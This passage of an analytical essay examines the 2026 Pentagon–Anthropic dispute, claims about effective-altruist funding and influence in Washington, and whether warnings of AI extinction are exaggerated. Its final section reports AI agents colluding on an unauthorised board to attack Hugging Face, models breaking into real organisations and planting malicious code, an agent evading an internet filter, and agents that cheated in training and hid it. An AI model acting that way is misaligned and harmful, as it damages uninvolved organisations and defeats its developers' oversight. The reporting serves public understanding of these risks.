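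Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same timeline. Anthropic had kept its two limits for two years and received nothing but praise. Nobody in the government called it a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. She also had Michael's memo, in which he said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers had told her that the Pentagon would worry about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. She concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by signing.

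Timing cannot show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. The severity of each measure is better evidence. Anthropic's refusal of essential terms is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth told every military contractor to end all business with Anthropic, since a caterer that uses Claude for its accounts cannot endanger a military operation by doing so. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so Katsas may be right about that exclusion and Lin about the other measures.

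### The power to stop buying and the power to blacklist

Nobody in the dispute denies that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Lin said so in both of her rulings. But Trump and Hegseth went much further than cancelling a contract. Their measures applied to different groups, and only the exclusion under the 2018 Act is still in force.

| Step | Who must obey | Legal position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
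| Buying AI from someone else | The Pentagon | Undisputed |
| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force after the 2–1 ruling |
| Designation under the older law | The Pentagon and contractors, for national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Ban on any business with Anthropic | Everyone who does business with the military, even in civilian work | Unlawful, according to Lin |
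| Order to stop using Anthropic | All federal agencies | Unlawful, according to Lin |

The Pentagon could have protected its operations by ending the agreement, moving to OpenAI and xAI, and writing "all lawful purposes" into future contracts. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon passed over these ordinary channels and invoked a rarely used law instead. The exclusion did add something, because cancelling one agreement would not have removed Claude from the products that contractors sold to the Pentagon. This is the best argument for using the 2018 Act, but it does not apply to a contractor's civilian work or to the agencies that run housing finance and veterans' care.

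The wider measures could have crippled the company. Anthropic told Lin that it might lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred corporate customers asked what the designation meant for them. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the government could treat them the same way without any findings or hearing.

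Henderson thought even the narrower exclusion went too far. She wrote that Congress had passed the 2018 Act to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She argued that, under the majority's ruling, a contractor in a dispute with the secretary would have to agree to his demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not decide the free speech question because she had concluded that Hegseth lacked the authority.

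Her objection matters to companies that have no interest in AI risk. Suppose a firm sells mapping software to the Pentagon but forbids it to use the maps to track journalists. If the firm programs that limit into the software, it is manipulating the product's function in Katsas's sense. A future secretary could threaten to exclude the firm, and a court that asks only whether he acted reasonably would probably side with him. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise expects the government could use the Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

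Michael took the opposite lesson from the ruling, writing that soldiers "will sleep better" now that no private company would put its opinions into the chain of command. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since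 2018.

If Anthropic wins, contractors can again include its products in the software they sell to the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could still choose never to buy Claude again.

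## The argument that the movement is an organised influence with other loyalties

On Fox News, Michael spoke about money in Washington and a "coordinated campaign". He was claiming that a few rich donors fund the think tanks, fellowships and campaigns that warn of AI catastrophe, and so make a minority belief look like expert consensus. This accusation would matter even if the Pentagon never bought from Anthropic again. Other critics add that effective altruists are loyal to humanity rather than to the United States. The claims about influence and loyalty need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

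### The donors

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that David Sacks wrote on X in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because of "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that want strict AI rules. She counts hundreds of them and traces much of their money to four donors: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. By her count they have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Most of it came from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

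Nobody seriously disputes that the money is concentrated. Replying to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy objected to Sacks's description of its work but did not challenge the sum. It also publishes its grants, so "plot" is the wrong word. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks made out. The movement has no leader or official spokesperson, but hundreds of separate groups can still think alike if they apply to the same few foundations for money.

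Larger figures also circulate, and they cover different things. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, found $5.9 billion of spending over six years. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that total covers left-of-centre political causes, charitable grants, lobbying and "dark money". In its announcement, the Bull Moose Project rounded the figure to $6 billion and described all of it as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". If the total includes the movement's ordinary charity, that description is wrong. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, writes that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on health in poor countries.

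The group also says 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's founders, directors and staff went to Democrats. This figure covers one company rather than the movement, but it is consistent with the survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that stock market listings by the large AI companies could release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. People who grew rich from Anthropic shares could then fund the organisations that inspect AI companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators working in every AI laboratory, but an evaluator that depends on donations from Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. That conflict of interest is more worrying than the one Sacks described, and it could lead evaluators to understate the danger of AI as easily as to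 exaggerate it.

### The people in government

In 2025 an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Jason Matheny of "inserting personnel who share his AI-doomerism worldview" into government and its contractors. The accusation appeared in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. Matheny advised Biden on technology and national security in 2021 and 2022 and now runs RAND, a research organisation that has worked for the Pentagon since the 1940s.

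The official traced the plan to a speech that Matheny gave to effective altruists in 2017, when he worked at the intelligence agencies' research funding body. Matheny said that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" that effective altruists should pick, and that even "fairly junior positions" could carry great influence. He also suggested working for contractors and think tanks as another way in. The official used the word "infiltrate", but Matheny gave his advice in public, and other political movements give the same advice. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, for example, built a database of conservatives ready to work for a Republican president.

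RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it studies AI. According to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, RAND took $25 million from Open Philanthropy and heavily shaped Biden's 2023 executive order. RAND says that Matheny had no role in the order and that its researchers supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked. Both accounts could be true, because people who supply the technical detail of an order can shape it without drafting it. RAND earns more than $300 million a year, most of it from federal agencies, so a $25 million grant could pay for a large share of its AI research but would be unlikely to give the funder control of the whole institution.

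Open Philanthropy had much more influence over the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Matheny founded. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). While working at the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that such arrangements let AI fellows shape policy for the benefit of "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

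Buchanan answered that he had obeyed every ethics rule and reported only to Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. His best-known work, on chip export limits, handicapped the Chinese rivals of every American laboratory, so it is weak evidence that he favoured Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

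The *Examiner* concedes that donors often pick people who already agree with them, which seems the most plausible account of how the funding has influence. Open Philanthropy did not have to change Buchanan's mind, because its grants helped decide which of many sincere researchers got a post, a staff and an audience in Washington. Researchers with other views had no funder as large.

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of those who do learned it in the laboratories or in groups that the same donors support. In 2024 some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology objected when the Commerce Department fast-tracked Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, into its new AI Safety Institute. Yet the Trump administration also planned to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the institute's successor before changing its mind in April 2026, according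 to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

### Journalists, conservatives and churches

In May 2026 the *New York Post* claimed that the movement had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in leading newsrooms (*Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded*). Its main example was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets some of its funding from foundations linked to effective altruism and pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as *Time*, Bloomberg and NBC News. Adelstein, who blogs as benthams, replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that the funding was already public. Readers still have good reason to want the funding disclosed beside the articles, but they can't tell from a count of journalists whether the reporting was wrong.

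The *Post*'s September story calling effective altruists "woke elitists" also said they believed in "open borders" and poured their wealth into climate change and strict AI regulation, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026). The part about AI is fair, but the *Post* got climate change nearly backwards. Most effective altruists give it low priority, and critics on the left attack them for that.

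Humans First is a harder case for the movement's defenders. The group grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up with early money from Open Philanthropy. In spring 2026 it relaunched as a conservative campaign under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally of 6 January 2021. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, then signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, accused the movement of presenting its own agenda as conservative. Kremer said she had never taken Moskovitz's money and did not know who he was.

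The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, offers religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects about advanced AI, according to The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*. Its representatives also sent journalists a letter that two evangelical leaders had written to Trump. About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces to two non-profits whose leaders or donors have ties to the movement.

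Some of these links are loose. The *Review*, for instance, describes Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, whereas The Dossier, which is just as hostile, names Max Tegmark as its president. Still, donors linked to the movement do pay people to organise, draft and publicise, so Michael was right that there is a campaign. But the critics have not shown that the supporters are fake. Bannon has his own quarrel with the technology companies, and engineers who ask the government to slow their employers down are risking the value of their own shares. No one in the movement arranged for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, either.

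Opponents of strict AI rules also organise. One such political group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks and Michael allege that established AI companies encourage fear to get rules that hurt their competitors. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* predicts a cartel in which small firms cannot afford to comply with the rules and the leaders "pull the ladder up behind them".

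Effective altruists can be portrayed as fanatics even when the policies they support are attributed to a pursuit of market share, which a fanatic would not care about. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how conviction and self-interest can lead different groups to support the same law. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more on Sundays. Similarly, a sincere safety advocate and a cynical executive could back the same AI law.

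Whether a law protects the leaders depends on how legislators write it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups avoid most of the burden. A limit on how fast anyone may improve a model, which Amodei has asked for, would do far more to protect the leaders. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reports that the laboratories discourage current employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried ones tend to resign before they speak. This is evidence against the cynical reading, because a company that used extinction as marketing would presumably let them talk. But such a company might also prefer to leave the subject to its chief executive, so the evidence is only suggestive.

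### From funding to falsehood

Even if the critics are right about all the money, that would not show that the warnings are false. Adelstein told Roytburg that a danger is no less serious because some rich people believe in it.

Funding affects how strong a warning is as evidence. Someone might put the chance that AI is extremely dangerous at 1%, then hear ten experts raise the alarm. Each expert is twice as likely to do so if the danger is real as if it is not. If the experts reached their views independently, the odds double ten times and the estimate rises to about 91%. If nine of them merely repeat the first, the odds double once and the estimate rises to only about 2%. If a donor would have found ten willing experts whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 1%.

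If Weiss-Blatt's map is accurate, it is a good reason to stop treating the number of experts who warn about AI as evidence of the danger. But discounting funded experts only returns a listener to the estimate he had before he heard them, so Sacks would still need evidence about AI itself to show that the danger is small.

He would also have to discount only the people who depend on the money. Geoffrey Hinton made his career in neural networks decades before effective altruism existed, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in the 1950s. Bill Gates, who is richer than Moskovitz, did not depend on grants when he signed the statement on extinction. These people may all be wrong, but the movement's funding cannot explain their opinions.

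Even Trump's officials moved some way towards the safety advocates, a shift Fortune (2026) called a "policy pirouette". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that in May 2026 they were considering a formal government review of new AI models, although Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety tests.

### Public opinion

Effective altruists are far too few to account for the 63% of Americans in the *Politico* poll who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In a later poll by David Shor, a Democratic pollster, 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years, according to figures reprinted by thezvi. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after the pollsters reminded them of the risk from China.

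However, people can agree with a poll question without caring much about the issue. AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues by importance, about level with crime, and thezvi himself doubts that opinion has shifted as much as the poll numbers have.

Sacks accepts that the public is hostile to AI but blames donors for it. He points out that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, against 39% in the United States. The figures match an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reprinted in 2025. In that survey, Canadians (40%) were about as doubtful as Americans, and the Dutch (36%) slightly more so. A campaign aimed at Washington does not explain Dutch opinion well. Adelstein adds that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the subjects the donors fund.

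The polls also bear on a complaint by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. He compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because he sees in both a small, enlightened vanguard that claims special knowledge of humanity's future and restrains everyone else for their own good (ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026)). But a vanguard acts without the public's consent. If most voters want AI development to slow down, campaigners who press elected politicians to slow it are taking part in ordinary democratic politics, even if they believe they are smarter than other people.

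### Whether effective altruists can put Americans first

William Thibeau, who directs a project on the armed forces at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, set out the loyalty argument in Compact. People naturally love their own children more than strangers, he writes, and effective altruists treat this preference as a defect. He thinks they would end by "dissolving America in the name of humanity". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

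1. Soldiers and defence officials must put their own country's people first.
2. Effective altruists believe that everyone's interests count equally.
3. Whoever believes this will sacrifice compatriots when it helps others more.
4. Effective altruists should therefore have no power over national defence.

A serious school of moral philosophy supports the first premise. Thibeau cites Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher whom many readers class as a communitarian because he held that people can reason about morality only from within a community. In a 1984 lecture on patriotism, MacIntyre argued that we learn what courage and fairness are from particular people in a particular place, and that someone cut off from every such place would lose their grasp of morality. On this view, a citizen's duty to her country comes before any duty to mankind and is not derived from one.

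The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife only after working out that morality permits it. Soldiers might say the same of a comrade who defends them because he has calculated that it is best for the world.

The usual reply is that impartial morality can justify special duties to one's own country. In a 1988 article, the political philosopher Robert Goodin compared the state to a lifeguard. If everyone on a crowded beach swam out to a drowning man, they would get in one another's way, so it is better to give one person the job. Likewise, people are safer if each state is responsible for protecting its own citizens. A soldier can accept that responsibility without believing that foreigners matter less. An effective altruist could also support a strong American military because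 deterring a war saves lives abroad as well as at home.

Goodin's reply answers most but not all of the argument. A lifeguard has a special duty to his own stretch of beach only as long as that arrangement works, and he should leave it if fifty people are drowning on the next one. Suppose an officer could save a million foreigners by revealing a secret, but a thousand Americans would die as a result. Thibeau's ideal officer would immediately keep the secret, while a consistently impartial officer might hesitate, and commanders have a reason to dislike that.

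The first premise is also too strong. American officers swear to defend the Constitution, and the laws of war forbid them to kill foreign civilians out of proportion to the military gain, even when doing so would protect Americans. A loyal soldier therefore puts compatriots first only within limits. MacIntyre himself admitted that patriotism is a permanent source of moral danger, because it exempts some of a nation's projects from criticism.

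The second premise fits some effective altruists better than others. Adelstein says the movement doesn't require complete impartiality, and that people can give to effective charities while caring more about their mothers than about strangers. But *The Economist*, which defends the movement against cruder attacks, argues that the movement's way of calculating plays down duties such as keeping promises and looking after family (Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*).

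The White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The charge probably stems from work by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compared how intensely different animals may be able to feel. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, interprets the group's numbers as equating 32 shrimp with one human, but concedes that the researchers did not claim to measure absolute worth.

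Loyalty does affect AI policy in one way. In the worked example about racing China, the less terrible an American defeat would be, the smaller the risk of disaster worth accepting to avoid it. A longtermist official who expects humanity to recover from a Chinese victory could therefore sincerely recommend more caution than most Americans would choose. Her superiors need to know she is assuming this, and they can ask her to state it.

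Excluding people for believing that all people are equal would also exclude the many Christians in the armed forces who hold that all human beings are equal before God. In 1960 some Protestants feared that John F. Kennedy, as a Catholic, would take orders from the Pope. Security officials now judge applicants mainly on conduct, debts and foreign contacts, and the Pentagon's own vetting had cleared Anthropic.

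Thibeau's proposals are more moderate than his conclusion. He wants Congress to make the movement's grantmakers disclose whom they fund. He also wants AI suppliers to reveal the values they train into their models, certify that the models will carry out lawful orders, and submit to audits. A safety advocate could accept nearly all of this apart from the certification, which would reopen the dispute over Anthropic's two limits.

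### The charge from the left

Left-wing critics accuse the same people of too much American nationalism. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that CSET guided the Biden administration's export bans of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips. Several officials in a position to write the bans had worked at CSET and published on how export rules could slow Chinese AI. The article says effective altruists taught Washington to see AI as a new arms race.

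Thibeau and *Jacobin* agree that the movement has influence, but they can't both be right about its direction. The evidence on loyalty supports *Jacobin*'s view. Buchanan says he has worked throughout his career to ensure that the United States, not China, leads the world in AI. An impartial moralist could share that aim if she thought a democracy was more likely to handle the technology well.

But *Jacobin* probably gives CSET too much credit. Before Buchanan joined the White House, Trump's first administration had restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Leaders of both parties already wanted this rivalry, and CSET's researchers supplied detail and staff for it.

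## The argument that the warnings are exaggerated

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Michael outlined an argument about the danger itself rather than the people who warn of it.

### A resignation and a reply

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He did not call the companies' safety work a sham, but according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under, and he did not want private companies to decide alone whether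 to take such a risk.

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that two former colleagues backed him the same week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but that the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried.

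At a defence industry conference in Washington, Michael answered that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" in which AI puts 40% of Americans out of work and destroys humanity, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could limit the harm.

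The market is the weakest of Michael's three remedies. It gives a company reason to avoid only the harm it would have to pay for, and no company can pay more than it owns. If a firm worth $1 trillion risks an accident that would cost $100 trillion, its shareholders have a financial reason to guard against only a hundredth of the loss. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Markets are therefore much better at punishing the maker of a faulty chatbot than at preventing what Coxon fears, and Marks named commercial incentives as one reason developers carry on despite the danger. Coxon would probably welcome the other two remedies, but he wanted much more from them than Michael did, perhaps including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

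Michael made only brief remarks at a conference and did not set out a full case, but other sceptics have supplied the missing arguments. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction by AI, that earlier warnings did not come true, and that the harm AI has done so far consists of ordinary security failures. If they are right, the warnings give the government no reason to slow its armed forces or its laboratories.

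### Where the probabilities come from

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from records of many houses and fires. Under uncertainty there are no such records, so any probability is a judgement. Extinction by AI is a case of uncertainty. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, examines the comparisons that forecasters rely on instead, such as past accidents that caused mass deaths. It concludes that these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

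People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually break the question into steps. The philosopher Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They describe four ways humanity could survive, all of which must fail for humanity to be destroyed. Technical barriers might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or governments might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, it might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable a dangerous system.

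Someone who gives each of the four a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6% chance of extinction. With 80% for each, the answer is 41%, and with 20% it is 0.2%. Sensible, well-informed people could choose any of these estimates, yet the highest answer is more than two hundred times the lowest. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal object to this when they criticise the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic forecasts in environmental politics, and admit they have no special knowledge of AI.

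The published numbers also refer to different events. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, who was by then joining the board of OpenAI's foundation, warned that most people could die in an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is a different outcome from extinction.

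The Forecasting Research Institute obtained much lower estimates from a tournament it ran in 2022 and described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. They spent months trying to persuade one another, with little success.

| Who | Event | By when | Chance |
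|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | Human extinction | No date given | About 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

Hubinger's estimate is more than 25 times the superforecasters', even though his covers ten years and theirs almost eighty. The superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but no one has an established record of forecasting this kind of event.

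Many forecasters also expect AI to progress slowly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outdoes nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. If these forecasts are right, researchers have two decades to learn how to control such systems, and Coxon's deadline of 2030 is far too early. But the institute adds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so slow forecasts support Michael less than they did two years ago.

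Showing that an estimate of the risk is unreliable doesn't show that the risk is low, because the same objection applies to an estimate of 0.1% as to one of 10%. The Pentagon plans for a war over Taiwan even though it has no records from which to calculate the chance of one. Bessent, the treasury secretary, had no records to support his claim that nothing else would matter if China led in AI. An official who accepts judgements about China made without such records can't consistently reject warnings about AI for lacking them.

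Uncertainty counts heavily against the most confident pessimists. In 2025 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, reviewed Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quotes Goertzel as accepting that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but calling the leap from there to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination. His objection works against near-certainty but has little force against Hubinger's 10%.

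### Coxon's motives and earlier ties

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Coxon's finances don't fit this explanation well. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so he gave up the chance to profit from its share price. *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, says he also pledged in November to donate his equity, presumably what he held in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks still work at Anthropic and probably do gain when its value rises, but few companies try to attract investors by warning that their product might kill them. Sacks saw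 the claims as a reason to delay Anthropic's share sale and demanded that the company wait until someone had investigated them.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accuses Coxon of being a long-standing pessimist who joined the laboratories with an agenda and timed his exit for effect. The press had presented him as a programmer who became frightened by his own work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics that has reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022, by one account, he received a scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel describes the exact figure as "online gossip", since the records no longer seem to be public.

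Hindustan Times' profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, supports part of this. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, lived among self-described rationalists at Newspeak House, and says he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks people will die unless AI developers change course. He says he decided on his own to leave Anthropic and then asked members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his statements. But the profile fits poorly with a plan to infiltrate the laboratories. Coxon kept working on pretraining after a friend urged him to stop because it could be dangerous for the world. A former colleague at OpenAI remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety.

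How much his past matters depends on the claim. He said that people inside the laboratories are afraid, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names, so his character hardly bears on that claim. His past does matter to his view that they are right to be afraid, because he feared superintelligence before he had ever worked on a large model. His resignation is therefore not the independent discovery it first seemed to be. That makes his testimony less valuable but, like the movement's funding, is no evidence that AI is safe. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* accepts this while calling the movement's popular ideas absurd.

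### Alarms that came to nothing

According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Some warnings included a date. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. It did not happen in that time, which gives people who heard such predictions a reason to discount the next date.

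The discount should be limited, however, because a record of alarms about extinction can only contain false ones. Nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Similarly, surviving three rounds of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Predictions about the events leading up to a catastrophe are a fairer test, and the engineer made one. He was badly wrong about timing, but he may have been mostly right about the rest, since Anthropic reported "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research done by AI in August 2026.

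In an interview after his resignation, Coxon said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". If developers are still plainly in charge of their systems when 2028 begins, people should trust his judgement less, although he said only that this could happen, not that it would.

### What the agents did

Guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how the events of summer 2026 moved people whom years of talk about extinction had not. The most serious event was the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart during a test of their hacking skills, but they exchanged more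 than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, dating back to April, that its staff had set up wrongly. The Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had put malicious code in a public software library and that the code ran on 15 systems. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards.

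The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see these as failures of engineering. OpenAI's agents had cheated undetected in training and been rewarded for it, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, put them in a poorly secured test environment and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. The writers compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They also point out that every well-known incident happened in training or testing, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards.

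Zvi wrote in *AI #178* in July that OpenAI's main problem was "severe misalignment" and that more secure test environments would not fix it. He thought the models were determined to complete their tasks even by means they could tell nobody wanted, and that more capable models would hide this better.

Despite their different tones, both accounts trace the behaviour to training that rewarded cheating. The Breakthrough Journal article calls misalignment an incoherent idea, since people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. The first case is misuse, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers against its developers' instructions is misaligned in the ordinary sense, whether or not it has a will of its own. The comparison with test flights also has a weakness, because a prototype that crashes usually kills its own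 crew, whereas these tests damaged organisations that had not agreed to take part. Laboratories also use their most capable models internally before they sell them, so safeguards on the finished product come too late to prevent this kind of accident.

The incidents bear on the last two of the four ways to survive, harmless goals and reliable detection. They show that agents can pursue a trivial goal in ways their developers had forbidden, that hundreds of agents can work together on it, and that a leading laboratory may need a week to recognise its own agents' work. They do not show an agent trying to harm people, permanently escaping human control, or capable of killing anyone. They also do not show whether AI will ever become powerful enough to overcome everyone who tries to stop it. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill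 Us*, Coxon told CNN that there is "no risk of extinction" from current models and called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. Anyone who thought in June that developers could easily contain their agents should now be more worried, but nobody has a way to work out how much more.

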